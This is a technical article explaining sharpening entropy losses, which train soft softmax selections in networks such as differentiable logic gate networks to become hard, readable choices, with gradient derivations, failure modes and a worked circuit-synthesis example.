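# Sharpening entropy losses: training soft selections in neural networks to become hard, readable choices

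## Soft selections, hard choices and entropy

A sharpening entropy loss is a term added to a neural network's training loss to push each of the network's internal choices toward a single option. It applies to networks that contain explicit choices, such as which earlier signal to connect to a unit, which operation the unit should apply, or which branch of a program to keep. During training, such a network mixes all the options for each choice in learned proportions, and the added term penalizes this mixing. If it works, almost all the weight in each mixture ends up on one option, and a person can write the trained network down as a circuit, a rule or a short program.

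Hard choices can make networks faster as well as more readable. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained networks made only of logic gates, which classified more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

### Why the options get blended

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A hard choice, meaning a selection that uses exactly one option, provides no useful gradient for the scores that determine it. Suppose a unit takes whichever of two signals has the higher score, and signal A has 2.0 while signal B has 1.9. Raising B's score to 1.95 leaves the unit's output unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is zero. When B overtakes A, the output jumps, and the derivative is undefined at the jump.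 The gradient therefore can't be used to determine whether B would have been the better choice. Trying every combination is also infeasible. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible gate assignments in one logic network for handwritten digits at about 10^462,382 (16 options at each of 384,000 neurons).

The usual way around this is the softmax. The network stores one real number z_m, called a logit, for each option m, and the softmax turns the n logits into n positive weights that sum to 1:

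s_m = exp(z_m / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The unit then receives the weighted sum of all the options, which is a soft selection. Raising B's logit now shifts the output slightly toward B, and the gradient shows whether that lowers the loss.

τ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. With logits (2, 1, 0) and τ = 1, the weights are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). At τ = 10 they flatten to (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), and at τ = 0.1 the first weight exceeds 0.9999.

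The drawback of the blend is that it is hard to read. Suppose that after training, a unit's input is 40% of signal x1, 35% of x2 and 25% of x3. No wire in a circuit carries 0.4·x1 + 0.35·x2 + 0.25·x3, and no line of an ordinary logic program contains it. Calling the input "x1" because x1 has the largest share would misdescribe the network. When x1 is 0 and the other two signals are 1, the blend is 0.6 instead of 0, and everything downstream has been trained to work with 0.6.

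### Measuring how hard a selection is

A weight vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere is one-hot. A softmax with finite logits never quite gets there, so one needs a measure of how far off it is. Entropy is the usual one:

H(s) = −Σ_m s_m log s_m

Entropy H is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a one-hot vector and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n weights are equal. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to picture because it gives the effective number of options.

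| Weights | H (nats) | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 3.00 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.030 | 2.80 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.112 | 1.12 |

Entropy falls only slightly when one option first takes the lead, and once that option dominates, most of the remaining entropy comes from the small leftover weights. In the middle row, one option already holds half the weight, yet the entropy (0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322) is still 94% of the maximum. In the last row, about four fifths of the entropy comes from the two leftover weights of 0.01.

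Low entropy guarantees that one option dominates. H is the average of −log s_m under the weights themselves, and an average cannot be smaller than its smallest member, which here is −log of the largest weight. The largest weight is therefore at least exp(−H). *DiPRL* (2026), on learning control policies in the form of programs, uses this inequality to justify an entropy penalty. If H is at most ε, keeping only the top option discards at most ε of the weight. For the last row of the table, the bound allows a loss of about 0.11, and the actual loss is 0.02. The bound covers only weight, so discarding an option with a small weight can still change the output a great deal.

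The softmax weights are the unique weights w that maximize Σ w_m z_m + τH(w), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the entropy term rewards spreading the weight. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) proves this standard result as part of a method for image recognition. Lowering the temperature hardens the weights without changing the logits. A sharpening loss instead does not change the temperature. It adds σH(s) to the training loss for every selection s, where σ is the penalty strength, so that training pushes the logits apart.

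### Conversion, and what it can change

Conversion, also called discretization or extraction, is the step after training that replaces each soft selection with its largest-weight option. The trainable network, which blends options, is the relaxed network, and the result of conversion is the extracted model.

The differentiable logic gate network of Petersen and colleagues is the simplest example of this step. Each neuron takes two inputs from the previous layer. These connections are chosen at random before training and then stay fixed, so a neuron learns only which logic gate to be. There are 16 possible gates, because a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four possible input pairs. They include AND, OR and XOR, as well as gates that pass one input through or always output the same value. The neurons in the last layer are divided into one group per class, and the network predicts the class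 whose group outputs the most 1s.

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) explain in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that gradient descent cannot train such a network directly, because gates accept only 0s and 1s and the choice of gate is discrete. To solve the first problem, they extend each gate to inputs a and b from 0 to 1. Its output becomes the probability that the original gate would return 1 if its inputs were independent and equal to 1 with probabilities a and b. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. These formulas match the truth tables when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To solve the second problem, they give each neuron 16 logits, which a softmax turns into weights, and the neuron outputs the weighted average of all 16 gates.

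A neuron whose weights have settled at 0.5 on AND, 0.3 on OR and 0.2 on XOR becomes an AND gate after conversion, and so does one with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on the same gates.

| Inputs | Blend (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Blend (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

Conversion moves the first neuron's output by half of its full range on two of the four inputs, but never moves the second neuron's output by more than 0.02. A single shift may be harmless, but a network has many thousands of neurons, and each layer passes its altered outputs to the next.

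The discretization gap is the resulting change in performance between the relaxed network and the extracted model. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) defines it as the signed change in expected loss, so conversion can in principle improve performance, while Yousefi and colleagues use the absolute difference in accuracy. Under either definition, an extracted model with a gap of zero may still be poor, because the relaxed network may have been poor. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* adds that picking the largest-weight gate in every neuron need not give the best discrete network, even when the gap is zero.

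Without any measures to reduce it, the gap can be small on easy problems. In their 2022 experiments, Petersen and colleagues found that most neurons settled on one gate unaided, and the gap on handwritten digits stayed below 0.1%. On harder problems, Yousefi and colleagues report accuracy losses of about 3%, and gaps that grow with depth on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also measured the entropy of every neuron after training, and counted a gate as unused if its entropy had not fallen to the level of the lowest 2.5% of freshly initialized neurons. In a 12-layer network, 49.81% of the gates were unused, many of them in the early layers.

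The gap can be much larger than 3%. *Transformer programs* are networks similar to language models, but constrained so that a person can print them as code. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that, on an arithmetic-style task, the training checkpoint with the best soft accuracy produced a program that got all the answer digits right in only 14.16% of cases. Hardening the choices gradually during training also reduced accuracy, because each drop in temperature changes the information that later computations receive. Four runs lost accuracy on the way, and only one kept 100% in its final program.

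Heavily blended neurons also make training harder. When the logits start as random draws from a normal distribution, the 16 gates nearly cancel out, so outputs in deeper layers drift toward 0.5 and the gradient shrinks at every gate it passes. Petersen and colleagues therefore start each neuron with about 90% of its weight on the gate that passes its first input through, which made networks deeper than six layers trainable. Such a neuron has an entropy of roughly 0.6 nats, against a maximum of log 16 = 2.77, before it has learned anything, so low entropy means that a selection is hard but not necessarily that it is right.

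### Fixed choices and choices that vary with the input

In a logic gate network the logits are parameters, so after training each neuron has one weight vector, the same for every input, which has to be converted to a hard choice only once. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Neural Combinatorial Logic Circuit Synthesis from Input-Output Examples*, call this kind of selection "constant attention".

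Other networks compute the logits from the input, so each input produces its own weight vector. Attention in an ordinary transformer works this way, as do the class probabilities of an image classifier. An entropy penalty on such a selection is averaged over inputs, so a low value shows only that the selection is nearly hard on most inputs, and the chosen option can still differ between them. Suppose a selection between two options puts all its weight on the first for half of the inputs and all of it on the second for the other half. The average entropy is 0, but the entropy of the average weights is log 2, the maximum, and no single fixed wire can replace the selection. Reading such a network requires a rule for which inputs lead to which option, which the penalty does not supply.

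### Entropy terms with the opposite sign

Many training losses include a term that rewards high entropy, and copying one by mistake would undo the sharpening described so far. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) subtract βH from the loss, where H is the entropy of the network's predicted class probabilities. This term, which they call a confidence penalty, is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network becomes certain about its training examples and generalizes badly. On handwritten digits, the test error was 1.17% with the penalty and 1.28% with dropout, a common alternative. One network could use both a confidence penalty and a sharpening loss, because the penalty acts on the network's answers and the sharpening loss acts on the choices inside it.

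Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has a similar term, the entropy bonus. It keeps the probabilities of different actions spread out so that learning does not settle on one action too early. Internal selections can also commit prematurely, becoming hard before training has found the best option. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) compared ways of routing Boolean functions through a network. A method that made hard choices from the start committed early and stuck at 88.5% accuracy. A second method had an entropy bonus of constant size, which swamped the rest of the loss and left the routing completely diffuse. The second method reached 100% once the bonus was made to fade during training.

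*DiPRL* uses "entropy regularization" for a term that lowers entropy, whereas the "entropy-regularized" objective in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* raises it. The only safe way to tell the direction is to check the sign in the formula and whether the formula is minimized or maximized. The total loss in a running experiment offers another quick check. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and entropy are never negative, so their sum under a sharpening loss cannot drop below zero. In the diffuse run of *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, the total loss was about −0.36, which is possible only if the loss rewards entropy.

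### Where the idea came from

Penalizing a model for its own entropy predates the networks above. Brand (1998) proposed it for probabilistic models in *Structure discovery in conditional probability distributions via an entropic prior*. The report had circulated since October 1997, and it appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in 1999 as *Structure Learning in Conditional Probability Models via an Entropic Prior*. A prior states how plausible each setting of the parameters is before any data arrive. Brand's prior is proportional to exp(−H(θ)), where θ is a vector of probabilities in the model. For a coin, this prior is twice as high at certain heads as at even odds. Finding the most probable parameters means minimizing the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, which here equals the misfit to the data plus H(θ), a sharpening loss with σ = 1. Because the misfit grows with the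 number of observations while H(θ) does not, a large dataset outweighs the prior.

Brand already wanted models that a person could read. He worked mainly with hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and emit a symbol at each step. The prior drove weakly supported probabilities toward zero, and a trimming step near the end of training deleted them, much as conversion does now. Brand trained one 100-state model on the abstract and introduction of his own paper. Training removed 94% of its transition probabilities, and the model then predicted the next character in the rest of the paper correctly 27% of the time, against 12% for a conventionally trained model. In a five-state version, the states corresponded to vowels, spaces and punctuation, word endings, and two groups of consonants, though Brand stressed that these were only correlations.

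In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio cited Brand and applied the idea to choices that vary with the input. They trained a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and penalized the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled ones, assuming that the classes overlap little. Across their first set of artificial problems, the average error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier without the unlabelled data. They also suggested raising the penalty slowly to avoid poor local minima. Belcak and Wattenhofer used the name "sharpening entropy loss" in their 2022 paper, where they applied the penalty to every softmax choice in a network that learns logic circuits.

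## Writing the penalty and following its effect on one choice

With a sharpening penalty on every soft selection, a network's total training loss is

L = L_task + σ Σ_{s ∈ S} H(s)

L_task is the task loss, and S is the set of all softmax selections. Belcak and Wattenhofer use this form, with binary cross-entropy on each output signal as the task loss. Their S includes both the wiring between units and the choices inside them. They write that the penalty "forces all softmax choices to eventually become 0 or 1". The gradient through a single selection shows when that holds and when it fails.

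When copying a value of σ from a paper, it matters whether the paper sums or averages the entropies. With a sum, the push on one selection doesn't depend on the number of selections. Belcak and Wattenhofer's largest networks had 4 layers of 40 units, which makes 320 wiring selections if every unit has two inputs. Averaging over those selections would make the push on each one 320 times weaker, so σ would have to be 320 times larger to compensate.

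In code, it is safest to compute log s_m with a log-softmax function and then multiply by s_m. Taking the log of s_m directly fails when a very small weight rounds to zero, because 0 · log 0 evaluates to NaN instead of the correct limit, 0. Masked options whose logits are set to minus infinity cause the same error even with a log-softmax, so the sum should skip them.

### The push on each logit

Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to the negative gradient of the loss. The penalty's share of that change is −σ ∂H/∂z_j, or the push on option j for short. At temperature 1, changing one logit changes every weight:

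∂s_m/∂z_j = s_m(1[m = j] − s_j)

The bracket 1[m = j] is 1 when m = j and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the derivative of H gives

∂H/∂z_j = −Σ_m (log s_m + 1) ∂s_m/∂z_j
= −s_j(log s_j + 1) + s_j Σ_m s_m(log s_m + 1)
= −s_j(log s_j + H)

The last line follows because the weights sum to 1 and Σ s_m log s_m = −H. The push is therefore σ s_j(log s_j + H).

The same gradient appears in work on reinforcement learning for language models, where the options are possible next words. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives it in the form above. *STARE* (2026) writes it as the weight times the difference between the option's surprisal, −log s_j, and the entropy, which is the average surprisal. Descent raises the logits of options less surprising than average and lowers the rest.

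An option's logit rises if its weight s_j is greater than exp(−H). Since exp(H) is the effective number of options, this cut-off is the weight each would have if that many options shared the total equally. For the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), H = 1.030 and the cut-off is 0.357. With σ = 1, the pushes are as follows.

| Weight | log s_j + H | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.337 | +0.168 |
| 0.3 | −0.174 | −0.052 |
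| 0.2 | −0.580 | −0.116 |

One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (0.56, 0.27, 0.17) and lowers the entropy to 0.978. The pushes within a selection always sum to zero, so their sum is a handy way to check an implementation.

More than one option can be above the cut-off. Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) report a real case in *Fair DARTS*, from architecture search, where a softmax chooses the operation for each connection in an image classifier. One selection ended training with weights of 0.174, 0.170, 0.176, 0.112, 0.116, 0.132 and 0.118. The cut-off for these weights is about 0.146, so a sharpening loss would at first raise the top three together, with pushes of roughly 0.031, 0.026 and 0.033 at σ = 1, while lowering the other four. Only later would it separate the top three. The penalty would favour the operation at 0.176 over the one at 0.174, although Chu and colleagues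 remark that one can hardly call it better.

The penalty alone never changes which option has the largest weight. That weight is never below the cut-off, and above the cut-off the push grows with the weight, so the leading option gets the largest push. *Properties of Minimizing Entropy* (Ji, Néhale-Ezzine and Korablyov, 2021) proves a stronger result for a slightly different set-up, in which descent acts directly on unnormalized weights. The cut-off is the same, but the gaps between all the options widen, and only one option remains after a finite number of steps.

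Neither result carries over to a softmax, because the factor s_j shrinks the push on small weights. With weights (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), the second logit gets a push of −0.185 and the third only −0.042, so the two move closer together.

### Ties

If all n options have equal weight, log s_j = −log n and H = log n, so every push is zero. The penalty therefore can't sharpen a network's selection logits that all start at zero until something else makes them differ.

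Ties among only some of the options also persist. With weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the two tied options get the same push of +0.068 and the third gets −0.135. The third option's weight shrinks toward zero, and the selection settles at half and half with an entropy of log 2. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) uses this property deliberately, setting the logits of several likely image labels equal before minimizing entropy so that they all rise together.

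Exact ties are unstable, and random starting logits or noise in the task gradient will normally break them. The penalty then multiplies the small lead between two options by a constant factor at each step, even if the lead came only from noise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and σ = 1, the penalty alone increases the lead by about 5% per step, so a lead of 0.01 takes about 95 steps to reach 1.

### Two options

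With two options, the whole selection depends on one number, the lead d = z_1 − z_2. The first option has weight p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and log p − log(1 − p) = d. Differentiating the entropy gives dH/dp = −d, and dp/dz_1 = p(1 − p), so the push on the first option is

σ d p(1 − p)

and the push on the second is the same with a minus sign. Setting the derivative to zero gives d(2p − 1) = 1, which has its positive solution at d = 1.54, or p = 0.82. The push there is 0.224σ.

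| Weight p | Lead d | Push at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.097 |
| 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.224 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.140 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.007 |

The push fades near p = 1 because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than the lead grows. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, σ = 1 and no task gradient, the weight takes about 48 steps to go from 0.6 to 0.9. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes another 130 or so, and from 0.99 to 0.999 another 740, and the weight never reaches 1. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained with Adam, an optimizer that roughly divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Where the penalty supplies most of that gradient, the fading push slows training much less than it does under plain gradient descent.

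Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, found the same curve in image classifiers that adapt to new data by minimizing the entropy of their predictions. The push vanishes near a probability of 1 and at 1/C, where C is the number of classes. They call the loss of push near 1 "reward collapse" and treat it as a flaw, because an adapting classifier then learns little from its most reliable predictions. When they rescaled the push to correct this, one network's average accuracy on shifted images rose from 40.0% to 43.7%, but a second network gained only 0.9 points. The correction would help an internal selection less, because at p = 0.99 there is little left to sharpen.

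Training changes the logits, so the softmax multiplies the entropy's slope with respect to the weight, dH/dp, by p(1 − p). The resulting gradient with respect to a logit is largest at p = 0.82. Some papers describe the entropy gradient as largest near certainty. In *Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation with Maximum Squares Loss*, Chen, Xue and Cai (2019) plot the slope with respect to the weight, |dH/dp| = |log p − log(1 − p)|, which grows without limit as p approaches 1, and conclude that confident predictions dominate training.

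### When a useful blend survives

So far we have considered only the penalty. In a real network the task loss also has a gradient, and sometimes a blend gives the lowest task loss. The thresholds below come from direct calculation, not from a published paper.

Suppose a unit should output the average of two independent random bits, a and b. Its selection gives weight p to a and 1 − p to b. The two bits differ half the time, so the mean squared error is ½(p − ½)², which is lowest at p = ½. More generally, let the task loss be (k/2)(p − ½)², where k measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the blend. For the two bits, k = 1. The total loss is

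(k/2)(p − ½)² + σH(p)

The total is σ log 2 at the blend and k/8 at a hard choice, so the hard choice has the lower total once σ exceeds k/(8 log 2), or about 0.18k. Gradient descent may still not find the hard choice. The second derivative of the total at p = ½ is k − 4σ, so the blend is a local minimum when σ is below k/4, and small changes to p in either direction raise the total.

When σ is between 0.18k and 0.25k, the outcome depends on where the selection starts. For k = 1 and σ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.139 at the blend and 0.125 at a hard choice. But a selection that starts between 0.15 and 0.85 returns to the blend, because the loss rises on either side of it, peaking at p = 0.145 and p = 0.855. Above σ = k/4 these peaks disappear, and any lead one option has over the other grows.

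A selection that is already hard can stay hard under a much weaker penalty. As p approaches 1, the entropy's slope becomes steeper than any finite task slope, so both corners are local minima for every positive σ. But at σ = 0.1 and k = 1, the penalty outweighs the task only once p exceeds 0.993.

If the best blend is lopsided, a weak penalty distorts it without making it hard. For example, if the task's optimum moves to p = 0.6 while k stays at 1 and σ is 0.1, the selection settles at about 0.67. The network loses some accuracy and is no easier to read.

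Researchers in integer programming, who look for the best solution made only of 0s and 1s, compare curvatures in a similar way. *A Vectorized Positive Semidefinite Penalty Method for Unconstrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2024) relaxes each variable x to the range from 0 to 1 and adds a penalty proportional to x − x². It shows that no intermediate value can be a local minimum once the penalty's downward curvature exceeds the objective's upward curvature. *Relax and penalize* (2023) proves that, with a strong enough penalty of this kind, the relaxed problem has the same global minima as the original. That guarantee covers only the lowest points overall, so gradient descent can still stop at a higher local minimum.

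The k/4 threshold depends on the task loss being smooth at the blend. If the task loss is c|p − ½|, as it can be when a network trains on absolute error, it has a kink at p = ½ and a slope of size c on either side. The entropy has zero slope at p = ½, so the blend remains a local minimum no matter how large σ is.

### Premature commitment

A blend that survives leaves the network hard to read, but a selection can also harden on the wrong option. Again by direct calculation, suppose that the first of two options is wrong and that the task loss rises with slope G in its weight p. Switching fully from the right option to the wrong one would then add G to the task loss. The combined push from the task and the penalty on the wrong option's logit is

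p(1 − p)(σd − G)

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the task and penalty terms, so it affects how fast the selection changes but not the direction. The wrong option gains weight whenever its lead d exceeds G/σ. As d grows, the penalty term exceeds the task term by more, so the selection does not reverse while G stays the same.

The table compares a weak penalty with a strong one at G = 0.2. The last column assumes that both logits start as draws from a standard normal distribution and that the penalty applies from the first step.

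| σ | Lead at which the wrong option hardens | Its weight at that lead | Chance of starting beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 44% |

At σ = 1, the outcome is close to random, even though the task gradient always favours the right option. Early in training it can be worse, because the rest of the network is still unsettled and the task gradient may favour the wrong option for a while. The penalty then locks in that preference.

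Correcting the mistake later is difficult. Once the wrong option has a weight of 0.99, its lead is 4.6, and at σ = 1 the task slope would have to exceed 4.6 to reverse it, 23 times the slope in the example. Removing the penalty helps only slowly, because the task's own push on the logit, Gp(1 − p), is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The usual remedies therefore delay the penalty or raise it gradually.

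The same reasoning works for any number of options. Let g_j be the slope of the task loss in the weight of option j, and let ḡ be the average of these slopes under the current weights. The total push on logit j is

s_j[(ḡ − g_j) + σ(log s_j + H)]

In the example with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), suppose the third option is the right one and choosing either of the others would add G to the task loss. The third option's logit rises only if 0.8G exceeds 0.58σ, so at σ = 1, G must be more than 0.72. Automatic differentiation supplies the g_j as the gradient of the task loss with respect to the softmax output, so one can compare the task and penalty terms for any selection during training.

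Experimental results fit this account. *DiPRL* eases its entropy penalty once the entropy of a program's structure falls below a target. On a task where an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, a small positive target gave an average reward of 0.95 over three runs, while a target of zero gave 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.43. The paper attributes the lower reward to premature collapse into a program that is too simple. The two settings performed similarly on the other four tasks compared, so the evidence that a zero target does harm comes from one task and three runs.

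*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. On corrupted images, a substantial fraction of the errors were near misses, with the correct class scoring just below the wrong winner. Minimizing entropy pushed the correct class further down. No labels are available in that setting, so nothing corresponds to G, and any lead is enough for the wrong class to harden.

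### Other penalties with their minima at the corners

Entropy is one of many functions that are lowest when a single option has all the weight. A common alternative is 1 − Σ s_m². Chen and colleagues minimize an equivalent loss, −Σ s_m² up to a constant factor, which they call the maximum squares loss. The push from 1 − Σ s_m² on logit j is 2σs_j(s_j − Σ s_m²), so the cut-off is the sum of squared weights. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the cut-off is 0.38, and the pushes at σ = 1 are +0.120, −0.048 and −0.072, which follow the same pattern as with entropy but are weaker.

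For two options, the squared penalty equals 2p(1 − p). Near a tie it has the same slope and curvature as the entropy, so both gradients tend to zero at the same rate as p approaches 0.5. *Threshold-adaptive Unsupervised Focal Loss for Domain Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation* (2022) notes this vanishing gradient for the squared penalty. The two penalties differ near the corners. At p = 0.99, the squared penalty's push is 0.019σ, less than half the entropy's 0.045σ.

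This difference affects both of the failures above. With the quadratic task loss, the squared penalty has a single threshold at σ = k/4. The blend is the only minimum below that threshold, and the hard choices are the only minima above it, so there is no range of σ where the result depends on the starting point. Premature commitment is also limited. The wrong option hardens only if 4p − 2 exceeds G/σ, and 4p − 2 is at most 2, so an option that raises the task loss by more than 2σ cannot harden. At σ = 0.05 and G = 0.2, a selection under the squared penalty always recovers, whereas under entropy it stays wrong if the wrong option's lead exceeds 4.

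Chen and colleagues compared the two penalties on classifiers that had to adapt to unlabelled images from a new source. Across six pairs of sources, average accuracy was 85.6% with the squared penalty and 84.1% with the entropy penalty. The result is weak evidence about selections inside a network, because the coefficient was ten times higher for the squared penalty and both penalties acted on the classifier's predictions.

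Researchers disagree about how a corner-seeking penalty should behave near the middle. Chu and colleagues want a gradient close to zero around 0.5, so that weights can fluctuate before they settle. They advise against a penalty based on −|p − 0.5|, because its slope is the same size everywhere and it drives weights to the corners too early. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp-Peak Functions for Exactly Penalizing Binary Integer Programming*, instead require a slope bounded away from zero everywhere. This rules out x(1 − x), which is flat at ½, and their examples include 1 − |2x − 1|.

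*Computing Binary Integer Programming via A New Exact Penalty Function* (2025) gives a one-variable problem where a penalty built from powers of |2x − 1| leaves a local minimum at x = ½, no matter how strong the penalty is. With the paper's piecewise cubic penalty, the only minima are 0 and 1 once the strength exceeds 1/6.

Each requirement prevents a different failure. A penalty that is flat in the middle gives the task loss time to rank the options, but a blend can persist there. A sharply peaked penalty removes such blends, including those at a kink in the task loss, but it also turns small accidental leads into hard choices. The comparison below is again calculated directly for two options, using the quadratic task loss for blends and the slope G for wrong options.

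| Penalty | Slope at a tie | No blend survives above | A wrong option hardens when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | zero | σ = k/4 | d > G/σ |
| 1 − Σ s_m² | zero | σ = k/4 | 4p − 2 > G/σ |
| ½ − \|p − ½\| | ±1 | σ = k/2 | σ > G, with any lead |

Chu and colleagues use the penalty −(p − 0.5)², averaged over options, and call it the zero-one loss. They apply it to sigmoids, which give each option its own weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights to sum to 1. Several options can therefore end at 1 together, as intended, but *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) points out that this becomes a problem when the final network may keep only one. Chu and colleagues state that their loss cannot be applied directly to a softmax, where raising one weight lowers the others.

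## A complete case: a logic circuit learned from examples

Belcak and Wattenhofer's short workshop paper, which named the sharpening entropy loss, trains a network on examples that each pair a string of input bits with the correct output bits. A person can read the trained network as a circuit. The paper calls the problem circuit synthesis when the examples cover every possible input, and circuit induction when some are missing. In both cases the circuit has to reproduce the examples, and in induction it also has to give the correct outputs for the missing inputs. The circuits have no memory, so the output depends only on the current input.

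### Three kinds of unit

Petersen and colleagues fix the wires and learn the gates. Belcak and Wattenhofer instead choose one kind of unit before training, use it throughout the network, and learn the wires. They tried three kinds of unit. Each had to be universal, which means that enough copies of it, suitably wired, can compute any Boolean function.

The simplest unit takes two signals, a and b, and outputs 1 − ab. They call it an and-inverter gate (AIG), and it is better known as NAND. Its output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND gates are enough to build any circuit, but even XOR takes four of them in three layers:

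n = 1 − ab
p = 1 − an, q = 1 − bn
output = 1 − pq

Adding two bits and a carry requires the XOR of three signals. Chaining two of these XOR circuits takes six layers, and the networks in the paper had at most four. Designs with fewer layers may exist for some tasks, but having too few layers could explain some of this unit's errors.

The second unit is a look-up table (LUT) with four inputs, modelled on a component of reconfigurable chips. It stores 16 trainable numbers, one for each combination of four bits. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the output is the matching entry. Otherwise each input splits the table in two, giving weight i to the half where that input is 1 and 1 − i to the half where it is 0. For a smaller table with only two inputs, this works out as

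ab·T₁₁ + a(1 − b)·T₁₀ + (1 − a)b·T₀₁ + (1 − a)(1 − b)·T₀₀

A two-input table computes XOR when T₁₀ and T₀₁ are 1 and the other two entries are 0. A four-input table can represent any of the 2^16 = 65,536 Boolean functions of its inputs, so one unit can replace many NAND gates.

The entropy penalty covers only softmax choices, and the table entries don't pass through a softmax, so the penalty doesn't push them toward 0 or 1. A trained table could contain a 0.6 even though every wire is hard, and someone would have to round it before building the circuit. Belcak and Wattenhofer do not describe a rounding step.

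The third unit, the LUT-adder block (LAB), combines a look-up table with a one-bit adder. It gives the network a head start on arithmetic. Belcak and Wattenhofer define its output as

α₁(Σ mod 2) + α₂·1[Σ ≥ 2] + α₃·LUT(i), where Σ = i₁ + i₂ + i₃

The three weights α come from a softmax, so the unit learns whether to output the adder's sum bit, its carry bit or the table entry. The sharpening loss applies to this choice as well as to the wires.

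As written, the adder's outputs jump when the sum of its inputs, Σ, reaches 2. With inputs 1, 1 and 0, the sum bit is correctly 0 and the carry 1. If the two 1s are only 0.99, Σ is 1.98, so the sum bit becomes 1.98 and the carry 0, both badly wrong although the inputs are almost exactly right. The carry's gradient is also zero except at the jump, so it gives training no information about how to wire its inputs. The LAB scored slightly below the plain table on most of the datasets. Belcak and Wattenhofer attribute this to the LAB's larger number of parameters, but the jump is another possible cause.

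### Wiring by softmax

Each input of each unit is a soft selection over the outputs of all earlier layers, including the network's own inputs. For a unit in layer k, with s the softmax weights of one of its inputs, the input is

i = Σ_{l<k} Σ_n s_{l,n} o_{l,n}

where o_{l,n} is the output of unit n in layer l, and layer 0 holds the network's inputs. The weights sum to 1 over all layers together, so a signal from the layer just below competes with one from the far end of the network. The XOR circuit illustrates why these long connections are useful. Its second-layer gates need a and b again, and without long connections the network would have to spend units on carrying those signals forward.

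The logits for one selection form a matrix with one row per earlier layer and one column per signal in the widest of those layers. If the layers differ in width, some entries correspond to no signal, and an implementation has to mask them so that they receive no weight.

Belcak and Wattenhofer either took the network's outputs from fixed units of the last layer or added a selector, one more layer of softmax choices, to choose the output units. Half of their configurations had selectors, which improved the NAND networks but made the other two kinds worse.

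The number of options per selection grows quickly with depth. A network that adds two 4-bit numbers has 8 input signals, so with 40 units per layer, each selection has 8 options in the first layer, 48 in the second, 88 in the third and 128 in the fourth. In a NAND network, the 320 selections have 21,760 logits between them. If every selection were uniform, their entropies would add up to about 1,220 nats, while the binary cross-entropy of a network that always outputs 0.5 is only 0.69 nats per output bit. The total loss can therefore jump when the penalty starts, even if nothing has gone wrong, so it is better to log the cross-entropy and the entropy penalty separately.

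In this problem, the task loss already favours hard choices to some extent, because the correct outputs are all 0 or 1 and blending two signals that disagree usually gives a value in between. Suppose gate p in the XOR circuit takes 90% of its first input from a and 10% from b. For a = 1 and b = 0, the final output is 0.9 instead of 1, and the cross-entropy is 0.105 instead of 0. Training can lower the loss by moving the remaining 10% to a.

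Blends can still remain where they don't increase the task loss. If two earlier units compute the same signal, any mixture of the two reproduces it exactly, and only the penalty favours picking one. Many of the 160 units may also have no influence on the output, in which case their selections receive no task gradient. A high average entropy before the penalty starts may come mostly from such selections, so it is weak evidence about the working part of the circuit.

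### The training schedule

Belcak and Wattenhofer trained each network for at most 100 epochs (passes through the examples). After some initial experiments, they set the penalty strength to σ = 1.0 and applied the penalty only after epoch 50. For the first 50 epochs, the optimizer could therefore search for a good wiring without the penalty pushing selections toward hard choices.

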